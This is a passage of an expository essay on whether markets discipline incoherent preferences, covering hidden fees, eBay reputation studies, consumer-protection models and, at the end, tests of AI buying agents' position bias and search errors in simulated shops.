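Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, considered what happens when trading is costly. Suppose each swap costs a trader £1 in booking fees, so no rival will charge less. On Monday, Nora expects to go to the concert, so she pays £1 to swap her film ticket for a concert ticket. On Friday she pays another £1 to swap back, and she has lost £2. If she had foreseen that she would change her mind, she would have kept the film ticket and saved the £2. Yariv and Laibson conclude that when trading has costs,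 Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. Ben's free trial fits this description, because cancelling took effort and he wrongly predicted when he would do it.

A market like this puts very little pressure to be coherent on someone who knows herself well. She can keep reversing her preferences indefinitely and lose nothing. The pressure falls on people who mispredict themselves, and they can escape it by predicting better, without becoming more consistent. So, as Laibson and Yariv also point out, the absence of Dutch books doesn't show that people's preferences are standard.

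### Traders who bid at random

Competition may also make up for a lack of skill. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers, and a sale takes place whenever the two meet. Their only rule was a budget constraint, which prevented buyers from paying more than the item was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their costs.

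Suppose three buyers value an item at £10, £7 and £4, and three sellers have costs of £2, £5 and £8. The total gain is largest when the £10 and £7 buyers trade with the £2 and £5 sellers, which creates £17 of value at a cost of £7, a gain of £10. If the £10 buyer instead trades with the £8 seller and the £7 buyer with the £2 seller, the total gain is £7, or 70% of the maximum. Random bidding can produce this result but usually doesn't, because one of the lower-cost sellers will probably have made a lower offer first. Without the budget rule, the £4 buyer might buy from the £8 seller, which would destroy £4 of value.

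In Gode and Sunder's auctions, the budget rule alone raised the traders' total gain close to 100% of the maximum. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. In their subtitle, they described the market as "a partial substitute for individual rationality". Three decades later, in *Importance of Being Intelligent*, Sunder (2022) still held that efficiency seems to come from the rules and structure of markets and social institutions.

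*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, however, repeated the simulations and found that the results depend crucially on a rule that had gone unnoticed. Each sale cancelled all the outstanding bids and offers, so everyone who had not yet traded got a fresh random draw. The budget rule also kept buyers from paying more than a good was worth to them, which real budgets and markets do not do. A shopper with £100 can pay £30 for something worth £10 to her.

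Efficiency is also a poor measure of protection against exploitation, because it ignores who gets the gains. If the £10 buyer pays the £2 seller £9.90, the trade is as efficient as it would be at £6. More importantly for Ann, the random traders were unskilled but not incoherent. Each had a fixed value or cost that the budget rule could use as a limit, and Ann has no such number for A, B or C. The experiment therefore suggests that a market can replace good bargaining, but it provides little evidence about whether a market can replace coherent preferences.

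### Hidden charges and the cost of educating customers

In both of these results, everyone can see the prices. Laibson also helped build the best-known model of what happens when some customers overlook part of the price. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) illustrates the model with a hotel that makes its money from extras.

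Suppose a room costs a hotel $100 to supply, and parking, phone calls and other extras cost it nothing. Naive guests compare room prices without thinking about the extras, and then pay $20 for them. Sophisticated guests expect the charges and accept $10 worth of inconvenience to avoid them, for example by taking a taxi instead of bringing a car. If 80% of guests are naive, the hotel earns an average of $16 per guest from the extras. Competition pushes the price of a room down to $84, where the hotel just breaks even. A naive guest pays $104 in all, while a sophisticated guest pays $84, or the equivalent of $94 including the inconvenience.

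An honest rival would not win the naive guests over by educating them. It could charge $100 for a room with free extras and advertise the first hotel's charges. But a guest who understands the advertisement now knows how to get a room for $94, so she stays with the first hotel and avoids its extras. The rival gains no guests and the first hotel loses $20, so neither has any reason to educate her. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The first hotel also can't turn sophisticated guests away, because it can't tell them from naive ones when they book.

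The result depends on the share of guests who are naive, *s*. An educated guest's stay at the first hotel costs $100 − $20*s* + $10, which is less than the rival's $100 when *s* is above one half. When *s* is below one half, an honest hotel can attract educated guests, so hotels advertise their charges and reduce them to $10, the most an educated guest would pay to avoid the inconvenience.

| Naive guests | Room price | Price of extras | Naive guest's total | Sophisticated guest's total |
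|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $84 | $20 | $104 | $94 |
| 60% | $88 | $20 | $108 | $98 |
| 40% | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100 |

Consumer education can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. When the naive share falls from 80% to 60%, the guests who learned save $6 each, but everyone else pays $4 more because fewer naive guests subsidise the rooms. Vickers (2021) calls this a "ripoff externality" in *Competition for Imperfect Consumers*, taking the term from the economist Mark Armstrong.

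Competition partly protects the naive guests. They pay $20 for extras that cost nothing to provide, but they get $16 of it back through the cheaper room. They would still save $10 a stay by becoming sophisticated, so they have an incentive to change. But the hotels, which know most about the mistake, lose money if anyone corrects it.

An unnoticed parking charge involves inattention rather than inconsistent preferences. But Gabaix and Laibson say their results would be the same if customers knew about the charge and underestimated how often they would incur it, which is closer to Ben's mistake. They expect customers to learn about any given charge eventually, as people with new credit cards did with late fees. In the meantime, new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges. In one survey, only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought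 the machine. At 10 cents a page, someone who prints ten pages a day will spend $1,460 on printing in four years, perhaps with a printer that cost $50.

British bank accounts used to work much like the hotel. According to Vickers, banks typically charged £20 to £25 each time a customer overdrew without permission, and in 2006 they made about 30% of their current-account revenue from these charges. About 12 million customers paid them regularly, some of them hundreds of pounds a year, and so subsidised the 42 million who rarely or never did. The Office of Fair Trading tried to challenge the charges as unfair, but in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the Office had no power to assess them because they were part of the price of the account. Regulators later made banks send customers text alerts and, under rules announced in 2019, replace fixed overdraft fees with an interest rate. Most banks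 set the rate near 40%. The regulator estimated that seven in ten overdraft users would be better off or no worse off.

### When competition gives nothing back

The naive hotel guest gets most of her money back because the hotel can keep cutting its room price. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, point out that some prices can't fall far enough for this to happen. Suppose a bank account costs £20 a year to run and brings in £60 a year in hidden fees. Competing banks would offer new customers £40 to join, except that people with no use for the account would then open one, take the £40 and avoid the fees. To keep them away, the banks offer nothing and keep the £40 as profit. If a regulator caps the fees at £30, customers save £30 and the bank's profit falls to £10. In this case the cap only reduces the bank's profit, although banks often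 object that they will recover the cost of consumer protection through higher prices elsewhere.

Competition can also fail when it has driven profits to zero. Heidhues and his co-authors show this with a model of lending. In a simplified example, Omar borrows £1,000 in December and can repay either £610 in January, or £210 in January and £790 in February. In January, he will count a payment due in February at half its value. The two instalments will then feel like £605, so he will choose them. But in December he believes he will count February's payment at 60%, which would make the instalments feel like £684, so he expects to pay the £610.

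Omar spends the loan on a holiday worth £700 to him, which seems worthwhile because he expects to pay only £610. He ends up repaying the full £1,000, which leaves him £300 worse off than if he had stayed at home, while the lender only gets its money back. There was no Dutch book, since Omar repaid exactly what he received, and no rival could have offered him a better deal without losing money. He didn't have to misjudge himself by much. If he had expected to count February's payment at 51%, the instalments would have seemed to cost £612.90, and he would still have expected to pay £610. In the model too, an arbitrarily small mistake about oneself is enough to cause considerable overborrowing. The simplest version assumes that lenders know exactly how impatient each borrower is and what he believes about himself. No real lender knows this, although one with millions of repayment records might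 make a good guess.

### How ratings discipline a seller

Sellers who treat customers badly may lose later sales if other people find out. In a village, people find out through gossip. The online auction site eBay had to build a substitute for gossip because its buyers usually paid strangers before receiving anything.

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes eBay's early rating system. After a sale, buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. A seller's score was the number of people who had given the seller positive ratings minus the number who had given negative ones, and eBay displayed it on all the seller's listings. Buyers saw this score before they bid, so a seller who cheated one buyer risked lower bids from later ones.

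Suppose a seller could save $10 by sending a chipped plate as if it were perfect. The buyer has an even chance of leaving a negative rating, which would cost the seller $1 on each later sale. If he expects to make thirty more sales, cheating would cost him $15 on average, so he is honest. If he expects to make only five more, it would cost him $2.50 on average, so he sends the chipped plate. He might also cheat if he could easily start again under a new name. Ratings therefore deter cheating only if buyers treat newcomers with some suspicion, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

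Ratings expose cheats much better than they expose money pumps. Ann prefers what she gets in every swap to what she gave up, so she might rate her trader positively after each of the three swaps in a circuit. Ben would be more likely to warn others, but only after seeing his bank statement.

To find out what a good reputation was worth, Resnick's team worked with one of its members, John Swanson, an established dealer in vintage postcards. His score was above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He prepared 200 matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own identity and the other under one of seven new ones. The service was the same in every case. In the 198 usable pairs, Swanson's usual identity sold 63% of its lots and the new identities sold 56%. The researchers estimate that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller. This estimate is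 fairly uncertain, and the data are also consistent with a difference of nearly zero or of twice as much. But the random assignment makes the result more convincing than those of earlier eBay studies, in which sellers with better reputations may also have had better goods or better photographs.

The researchers then bought items from three of the new identities and left one or two negative ratings for each, complaining that the goods were not as described. Across another 35 pairs, buyers paid these sellers as much as they paid new sellers with clean records. The buyers should probably have been warier, because in an earlier set of eBay sales, 0.7% went wrong when the seller had between 5 and 20 positive ratings and no others, compared with 2.5% when the seller also had one neutral or negative rating.

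Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found a much larger effect by following sellers over time. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 7% before his first negative rating and shrinking by 7% after it. Further negative ratings came faster but did less damage. Buyers may have been punishing the seller, but a seller who has decided to give up may also stop taking care, and he would then get bad ratings and list fewer items even if buyers ignored his score.

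### What happened when eBay added refunds

If a reputation is valuable because it protects buyers, it should lose some of its value when something else protects them. eBay provided a test of this when it added a buyer protection programme alongside its existing badges for reliable sellers.

Suppose a buyer pays $50 for an item, and the chance of receiving something worthless is 5% from an ordinary seller and 1% from a seller with a badge. Her average loss is $2.50 with the ordinary seller and $0.50 with the other, so the badge is worth $2 to her. If she can recover 90% of any loss, the badge is worth only $0.20.

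Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan found in *Reputation and Regulations* that the premium for the badge fell when eBay added protection. The market also became more efficient, because sellers improved their quality and bad sellers left at a higher rate. They estimate that protection raised total welfare by 2.9%. For buyers, the badge and the refunds are thus partial substitutes, but the refunds also improved the market in ways the badge alone had not. Similarly, Che, Katayama and colleagues found in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience* that a warranty raised the price of a car on eBay, but by less when the seller had a more established reputation.

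Refunds do not always improve a marketplace. Cai, Jin, Liu and Zhou (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay. In their model, protection makes buyers more trusting, which can attract dishonest sellers and encourage them to cheat more. Eachnet's data were consistent with this. The result may depend on who pays for the refund. A seller who cheats gains nothing if he has to return the money, but if the marketplace pays and can't recover the money from him, he keeps it and benefits from buyers' trust.

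### Inflated ratings and fake reviews

Reputation systems rely on customers to write reviews for strangers without pay. In *Reputation Failure*, Arbel (2020) objects on this ground to proposals to replace consumer regulation with reviews. A review is a public good, which everyone can benefit from whether or not they write one. Each customer therefore has a reason to leave the writing to others, and those who do write may not be typical customers.

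Resnick and colleagues report that about half of eBay's buyers left ratings, which is more than self-interest would predict, but that only 1% of the ratings sellers received were negative. This was partly because buyers feared retaliation, since sellers could rate them too and some answered a complaint with one of their own. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) found that the marketplace's overall quality improved after the change. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl found no increase in the number of badly rated sellers who left. Buyers became more satisfied with the sellers who stayed, especially the badly rated ones, probably because these sellers tried harder.

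Even without retaliation, many disappointed customers leave no rating. Suppose two sellers have each made 1,000 sales and have 99% positive ratings, but 700 customers rated the first and only 300 rated the second. The second seller is probably worse. In a field experiment on eBay, researchers changed the search results for a random group of buyers using a measure of quality that counted missing ratings against the seller. These buyers had better transactions and were more likely to keep using the site.

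Ratings can also be unfairly low. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a trust badge changes what sellers do* (2026), eBay redesigned its Top-Rated Seller badge because it thought the badge depended too much on feedback about things sellers couldn't control, such as a courier strike.

Fake reviews are a more serious problem because dishonest sellers can use them to exploit the system. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio followed products on Amazon whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The sellers typically refunded reviewers who bought the product and gave it five stars. The products' average ratings and sales rose briefly. When the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews went up, most of all for new products. This suggests that most of the products were poor, since real customers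 would have kept praising good products that had used fake reviews just to get noticed.

A shopper who trusts a fake review, like the buyer of the gilded watch, needs a law against lying. A US FTC rule in effect since October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including those generated by AI. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and using threats to suppress bad ones. Businesses that knowingly break the rule face civil penalties. A marketplace that only hosts other people's reviews is not liable under the rule, even though it can compare thousands of reviewers' accounts and spot fakes much more easily than any shopper can.

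## Whether protection makes people less careful

Refunds, cancellation rights and competition all reduce what an inconsistent person can expect to lose. According to the formula for coherence pressure, they should also give her less reason to change. She could respond in several ways. Ben, for example, kept putting off the call to cancel his free trial. If his bank refunded such charges, he might become less careful and stop noting when a trial ends. He might never discover that he procrastinates. Or his preferences might stay less coherent than they would have become after a few painful losses. These effects can occur separately. Ben could stop noting dates but still know that he procrastinates, or he could note every date and still dread the call.

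### Price caps and shoppers who stop searching

*Consumer Protection and the Incentive to Become Informed* (Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou, 2009) presents the best-known model of how protection can backfire. In the model, a legal limit on prices can make consumers less careful and so raise the prices they actually pay.

Suppose many shops sell the same kettle, which every buyer values at £100 and which, for simplicity, costs the shops nothing. A buyer sees one shop's price unless she spends £5 worth of her time searching, in which case she sees two and chooses the lower. Each shop can either charge a lot and rely on buyers who see only its price, or undercut other shops to win the buyers who compare. The shops won't all keep charging the same price. If they all charged £20, one could charge £19 and win every buyer who compared its price with another shop's. If they all charged almost nothing,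 one could earn more by charging £100 and selling only to buyers who don't compare. Prices therefore vary unpredictably from shop to shop, which is why searching is worthwhile.

In Vickers's example, about 95% of buyers search when there is no price cap. Suppose the government then caps prices at £50. If the same buyers went on searching, average prices would halve, but so would the saving from a search, from £5 to £2.50, which is less than a search costs. Some buyers therefore stop searching, and the shops, facing less competition, raise their prices under the cap until a search saves £5 again.

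| | No cap | Cap of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who search | 95% | 74% |
| Average price without searching | £10 | £17 |
| Average price after searching | £5 | £12 |
| Price plus search time | £10 | £17 |

A cap of £45 would end searching, and every shop would charge £45. Buyers would be better off than with no cap only if the government lowered the cap below £10.

In *Economic Models of Consumer Protection Policies*, Armstrong (2011) compares the buyers to drivers who stop locking their cars because the insurer pays for thefts. The cap harms every consumer in the model if everyone has the same search costs and the cap leaves some difference between prices. In reality, some people can compare prices on their phones in seconds, while others find it a chore. Vickers accepts that the result may be reversed when search costs vary. If most of the searchers in the example had no search costs,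 they would keep searching under the cap, and the cap would mainly do what the government intended.

A buyer who stops searching also harms other buyers, because shops can't tell who has compared prices and each searcher helps keep prices down for those who don't search. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2014) contrasts this with markets like the hotel with hidden extras, where careful guests pay less for a room because careless ones pay for parking. If protection made more hotel guests careless without reducing the charge for extras, the careful guests would gain.

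All the kettle buyers have coherent preferences, with or without the cap. They stop searching because it is no longer worth the effort, and would start again if the government abolished the cap. The model therefore supports the claim that protection reduces care, but not the claim that it reduces coherence.

### How deeply a firm exploits and how many people it reaches

*The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) models naive consumers, who mispredict their own behaviour. In its example, a lender offers one loan with fixed repayments and another with low minimum repayments and the option to repay early. A naive borrower chooses the flexible loan because she expects to repay early. She then pays only the minimum and owes much more interest than she expected. A sophisticated borrower foresees that she would be tempted to pay only the minimum, so she takes the fixed loan.

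In most earlier models, a fixed share of consumers is naive. Balzer and Young let consumers become sophisticated by making an effort, for instance by thinking a contract through or paying for advice. The effort costs some people more than others. A consumer makes it if the harm she would avoid, which Balzer and Young call the depth of exploitation, is greater than her own cost. The lender's extra profit from exploitation is therefore

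Share of customers who stay naive × extra profit from each of them

Deeper exploitation raises the extra profit from each naive customer but leads more customers to become sophisticated. A monopolist generally exploits less deeply than it would if nobody could learn, which also protects customers who never make the effort to learn. But it still exploits naive customers to some extent whenever that is profitable.

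The model assumes that people who don't foresee their own behaviour still know how much they would save by foreseeing it. Balzer and Young reply that someone may know she tends to misjudge contracts without knowing how she is misjudging a particular one. They also suggest that people may learn from experience or advisers, since large losses are more likely to make them reconsider. This seems reasonable for a ruinous loan but less so for small charges such as late fees.

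### A cap that leaves more people naive and better off

The numbers in this example are invented, and Balzer and Young do not analyse a cap of this kind. Suppose the cost of understanding a contract is spread evenly across customers from £0 to £100, and the firm's extra profit from each naive customer is proportional to the depth of exploitation. If the depth is £30, the 30% of customers with costs below £30 make the effort to understand the contract and the other 70% stay naive. The firm's profit is highest at a depth of £50. Half the customers then stay naive and lose £50 each, an average of £25 across all customers. The other half spend between £0 and £50 each on understanding the contract, an average of £12.50 across all customers.

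Now a regulator limits the harm to £30.

| | No cap | Cap of £30 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who stay naive | 50% | 70% |
| Losses per customer | £25 | £21 |
| Effort per customer | £12.50 | £4.50 |
| Total cost per customer | £37.50 | £25.50 |

Capping the loss at £30 instead of £50 makes people less careful but leaves them £12 better off on average. Customers who can understand the contract for less than £30 do so with or without the cap, so nothing changes for them. A customer who would need to spend £40 used to do so to avoid the £50 loss, and now accepts the £30 loss instead. Customers who would need to spend more than £50 lose £30 instead of £50.

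Reducing the depth of exploitation leaves nobody worse off, however the effort of understanding varies among customers. Each customer bears either the exploitation or that effort, whichever is the smaller burden. Reducing the exploitation can't make that burden larger. The kettle cap had the opposite effect because it limited only the highest price. Most buyers were paying far less than £50, so shops could raise prices a lot without exceeding the cap.

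Balzer and Young warn against judging a policy only by the share of customers who are sophisticated. In their model, a successful policy can reduce exploitation so much that fewer people find it worthwhile to protect themselves. The fall in the share from 50% to 30% under the £30 cap therefore doesn't show that the cap failed. A rise in the share can also be a bad sign, because it may mean that firms are exploiting people more and driving them to do more to protect themselves.

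### When firms respond to protection

Balzer and Young examine competition, consumer education, late safeguards such as cooling-off periods, and nudges. All four help consumers if the share of naive people is fixed, but any of them can leave consumers worse off if people choose how much effort to make and firms adjust their contracts.

Suppose the illustration also includes a cooling-off period, during which 20% of the customers who made no effort realise their mistake and cancel. Understanding the contract beforehand now saves only 80% of the depth of exploitation on average, because a careless customer may cancel anyway. Balzer and Young call the resulting loss of effort "cognitive moral hazard". The firm responds by raising the depth to £62.50. Since 80% of £62.50 is £50, half the customers still make the effort. Another 10% cancel, and the remaining 40% lose £62.50 each. The average loss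 across the market is £25 per customer, so customers have gained nothing on average from the right to cancel.

If the firm couldn't take more than £50 from any customer, the same right would help. Understanding the contract would then be worth £40, so only 40% of customers would make the effort, at an average cost of £8 across all customers. After the cancellations, 48% would lose £50, an average loss of £24. The total would be £32 per customer instead of £37.50. Customers would take less care than in the previous version but end up better off, because the firm couldn't respond by worsening the contract.

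Whether a late safeguard helps therefore depends on how much more the firm gains by exploiting people more deeply. Balzer and Young show that it helps if each proportional increase in depth brings the firm a smaller proportional increase in extra profit, regardless of how the effort needed to understand varies among consumers. In one of their counterexamples, strengthening the safeguard harms consumers until the firm is exploiting them as deeply as it can, after which further strengthening benefits them.

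A course on loan contracts can backfire if it helps only borrowers who could have understood them fairly easily anyway. These borrowers were the most likely to leave if the lender worsened its terms. Once they all understand the contracts, the lender can exploit the rest more without losing many of them. A course for the people who find contracts hardest to understand has the opposite effect.

Competition removes the monopolist's reason for restraint. A lender that made its flexible loan less harmful would also make it look less attractive to naive borrowers, who would go to a rival. Borrowers still gain from lower prices, but in some cases they put so much more effort into avoiding the worse contracts that they lose overall. More borrowers would then be sophisticated, and an observer might wrongly credit competition with correcting their mistakes.

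In the model, only nudges make consumers' preferences more coherent. A reminder or a default leads some consumers to act on their long-term plans, so they no longer need to foresee a lapse. This usually makes exploitation less profitable. But a firm that earns less from each naive customer also loses less when one becomes sophisticated, so it may exploit the remaining naive customers more heavily.

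Balzer and Young show that such reversals are possible but do not estimate how often they occur, which depends on how strongly real firms and consumers respond.

### What happened when America limited card fees

Lenders have long argued that limits on fees don't help customers, because banks will raise other charges or lend less. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues tested this in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009. From February 2010, a bank could charge a customer for exceeding her credit limit only if she had agreed to such fees beforehand, and more fee limits followed in August.

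The act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, even though banks market and approve the two in similar ways. The researchers compared them across 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks, from January 2008 to December 2012. Fees and interest charges on the two kinds of card had moved together before the act, so any divergence afterwards would probably be due to the act.

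Fees fell by $22.58 a year on the average account. Customers with low credit scores saved $57.69, and the others saved $7.59. Applied to all American card debt, the reduction came to $11.9 billion a year. The best estimate was that higher interest charges offset about 0% of this reduction, and the data ruled out an offset of more than 61% with 95% confidence. Even at 61%, customers would have kept about $4.6 billion a year.

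The act also required banks to print on each statement how much customers would save by repaying their debt within three years rather than making only the minimum payments. The share of accounts paying at the three-year rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. Agarwal and his co-authors estimate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about a two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved them. At least on these cards, limiting fees helped customers far more than encouraging them to be more careful.

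The study measures how banks responded, not how careful customers were, but its results limit how much harm carelessness could have done. If customers became more relaxed about due dates, the figures for total fees already include any extra late fees. Customers didn't borrow more either, as the act had almost no effect on average balances. The data cover only about two years after the limits took effect, so they can't show whether banks later left the market or redesigned their cards. Banks have offset more of their losses under other limits. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which banks recovered about 30% of the revenue they lost to a cap on the fees shops pay on debit cards.

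There is less evidence about care itself. The evaluation of Britain's scam refunds was inconclusive on whether they made people less careful. A study cited by Balzer and Young offers clearer signs of a response. Shoppers who could return goods free of charge ordered a wider variety of products and sent more of them back. This fits the idea that people choose less carefully when they can undo a purchase. But not every return is a sign of carelessness, since ordering two sizes of a jacket and returning one is a sensible way to find out which fits.

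### Does protection stop people from learning?

Klick and Mitchell (2006) argue in *Government Regulation of Irrationality* that people whom the law shields from the results of a bias may keep the bias or develop a worse one. They call this "cognitive hazard" to distinguish it from moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the loss.

Moral hazard and loss of skill would have different effects if the protection ended. Maya stopped reading the terms of offers when her bank began refunding most of her losses. If moral hazard is the only effect, she will start again when the refunds stop. But suppose that after five years without practice she would miss half of the suspicious clauses, so that reading would save her only £40 a year instead of £80. If reading also took her longer than before, using £45 worth of her time a year, she wouldn't start again, and the refunds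 would have left her less able to protect herself than she was before they began.

Klick and Mitchell accept that some protection may be justified. They ask lawmakers to weigh the harm a bias does against how much worse protection would make it and how easily education could correct it. For some biases, they think educating people or doing nothing would be better.

People sometimes learn from losses they aren't protected from, as the American bank's customers did for a while after paying a late fee. Balzer and Young also cite an experiment in which participants at first overestimated how much work they would do later. The participants became more accurate after seeing how much they actually did, and applied the lesson to a related task. Someone who is always rescued might never get this feedback.

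But losing money doesn't reliably teach people to be careful. The British cardholders who paid by hand bore every late fee and didn't improve. Subscribers go on paying for services they no longer want, apparently because each charge is too small to be worth their attention. Taking away their protection would cost them money and might not teach them anything. An institution can also reduce a loss and still tell people what they did wrong. If a bank refunds a charge and tells Ben that he has missed three cancellation dates this year, he is more likely to learn than if he had paid the charge and never read his statement.

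People may also learn to understand their inconsistency without becoming more coherent. In a study of payday loans that Balzer and Young cite, only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in future. The others were right on average, but they were still borrowing. Another study compared people's ideal, predicted and actual weights. Those who foresaw their own behaviour were further from their ideal weight than those who didn't, perhaps because a severe self-control problem is easier to notice. If protection had prevented people from learning this, they would have been less aware of their inconsistency, but not necessarily less coherent.

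None of these studies measures whether protection makes preferences less coherent. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiments that exploited people's preference reversals, but refunding the losses of some participants chosen at random. If reversals became rarer only among participants who weren't refunded, refunds would have kept the others from becoming more coherent. If reversals became rarer in both groups, watching the trades would have been enough to reduce them.

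### Traders who lose their money without learning

Economists use the term market selection for the way that people who keep losing money gradually lose their influence on a market.

Suppose Rosa and Paul each have £100 and bet every year on whether the summer will be wet or dry. The true chance of a wet summer is 50%, as Rosa believes, but Paul thinks it is 55%. Each divides all their money between the two outcomes according to these beliefs, and after the summer they share the whole £200 in proportion to what each staked on the correct outcome. Because Paul stakes 55% of his money on wet and 45% on dry, while Rosa stakes 50% of hers on each, his money grows by 10% relative to hers in a wet year and shrinks by 10% in a dry one. One wet year and one dry year leave him with 99% of what Rosa has (1.1 × 0.9). After a century with fifty wet summers, he has about £75 and she has about £125.

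*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) studies this process in a richer model. Two people have incomes that rise and fall in opposite directions, and they can buy contracts that pay out in whichever situation they choose. One knows the true probabilities, and the other makes the same mistake as Paul. In the simulations, the mistaken trader's share of all consumption falls from 49% to 43% over 100 periods on average, and it approaches zero in the long run. His welfare loss is equivalent to a permanent cut of about 6% in his consumption. Throughout, he attributes his losses to bad luck and expects to own nearly everything eventually.

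Economists usually count voluntary trades as improvements because both sides want them. Blume and colleagues object that the two sides of a bet agree to it only because they disagree about the odds. Each expects to win, and they can't both be right. Restrictions on trade might therefore help, even if the regulator knows no more than the traders about the true probabilities. A borrowing limit caps how much a mistaken trader can lose, and a transaction tax slows his losses. A stricter rule would let people trade only a safe bond, so that they could save and borrow but not bet.

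In the bond-only market, the mistaken trader's share of consumption rises from 49% to 53% on average. He is too pessimistic about his income, so he saves more than he needs to. He therefore puts off consumption for too long, but this lowers his welfare by less than 1%. The other trader no longer profits from his mistake. Without the contracts, neither trader can fully insure against a bad year.

When Blume and colleagues allowed each trader's belief to lie anywhere between 45% and 55%, the worst outcome for either trader was less bad when they could trade only bonds than when trade was unrestricted. This is a cautious test because it judges a market only by whoever does worst. They also note that unrestricted markets look better if traders learn the true probabilities, but restrictions can still be worthwhile if learning is slow.

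Restrictions like these weaken market selection. They leave money with people who would otherwise have lost it, so mistaken beliefs keep influencing what people buy and sell. But the mistaken trader in the model is coherent. He maximises expected utility, and his only fault is a false belief about probabilities, so the market selects for accuracy rather than coherence.

Ann, whose cyclic preferences led her to pay £3 a circuit, could run out of money in a similar way, but not all of the same restrictions would help her. A borrowing limit would stop her from going into debt to pay for more swaps. A tax on each swap would help her only if it was large enough to stop her from trading. If she would pay up to £1.50 for each swap, a tax of 60p on top of the trader's £1 would stop her, but a tax of 40p would raise the cost of a circuit from £3 to £4.20.

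## AI agents as buyers in test markets

Some people now shop through a buying agent, an AI system that searches, negotiates or pays on their behalf. Most buying agents run on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to answer questions and follow written instructions. Researchers have tested these agents in simulated shops and markets, where bad purchases cost no one real money. The agents make several kinds of bad purchase, and more coherent preferences would prevent only some of them.

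### Preferences that change with the layout

Cyclic preferences like Ann's seem to be rare in language models. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba choose between investments, given the average return and risk of each. The choices were transitive or very nearly so. But moving an investment to a different place in the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. These shifts changed the choice only when two options were almost equally attractive. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so an agent that deliberates might behave differently.

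A product's position on the page can strongly affect whether an AI agent buys it. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built ACES, a mock online shop that shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. The three main models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Claude the middle two. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. A seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales to Claude or GPT-4.1, or raise it by about 17% without losing sales to Gemini. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference,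 and the effect persisted when a plain text list replaced the web page.

Favouring products in the top rows is truly incoherent, at least from the customer's point of view, because the customer doesn't care where a stapler appeared on the screen. An agent that valued top rows for their own sake would be coherent. In principle, a trader who controlled the screen could run a money pump. Suppose Tara's agent owns a red stapler. The trader displays a blue one above it and offers to swap them for £1. He then displays the red one above the blue one and offers to swap them back for another £1. Nobody tried this in ACES, where each agent bought only one item. Tara is more likely to lose money by paying too much for a single stapler.

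The agents also missed bargains. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, missed a 1% discount in more than 63% of trials. This looks more like inattention than a conflict between preferences. The mistake costs the buyer little, since a 1% discount on a £20 lamp is 20p.

Nobody seems to have repeated ACES with 2026 models, and its results may not last. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top. Later evidence on position is mixed. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, but the study's models, such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are older than the three main ones in ACES. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway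 Cascades* (2026), most language models showed little position bias when the options appeared in random order, and people showed more.

### Taking the first offer

An agent with coherent preferences can still search badly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want tacos and somewhere to park, and her agent had to find a suitable restaurant, ask about prices and parking, and pay.

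In the simulation, a suitable meal was worth twice its average price to the customer, and an unsuitable one was worth nothing. Suppose the tacos cost $10 on average. She gains $11 if her agent pays $9 at a restaurant with parking, and loses $8 if it pays $8 at one without.

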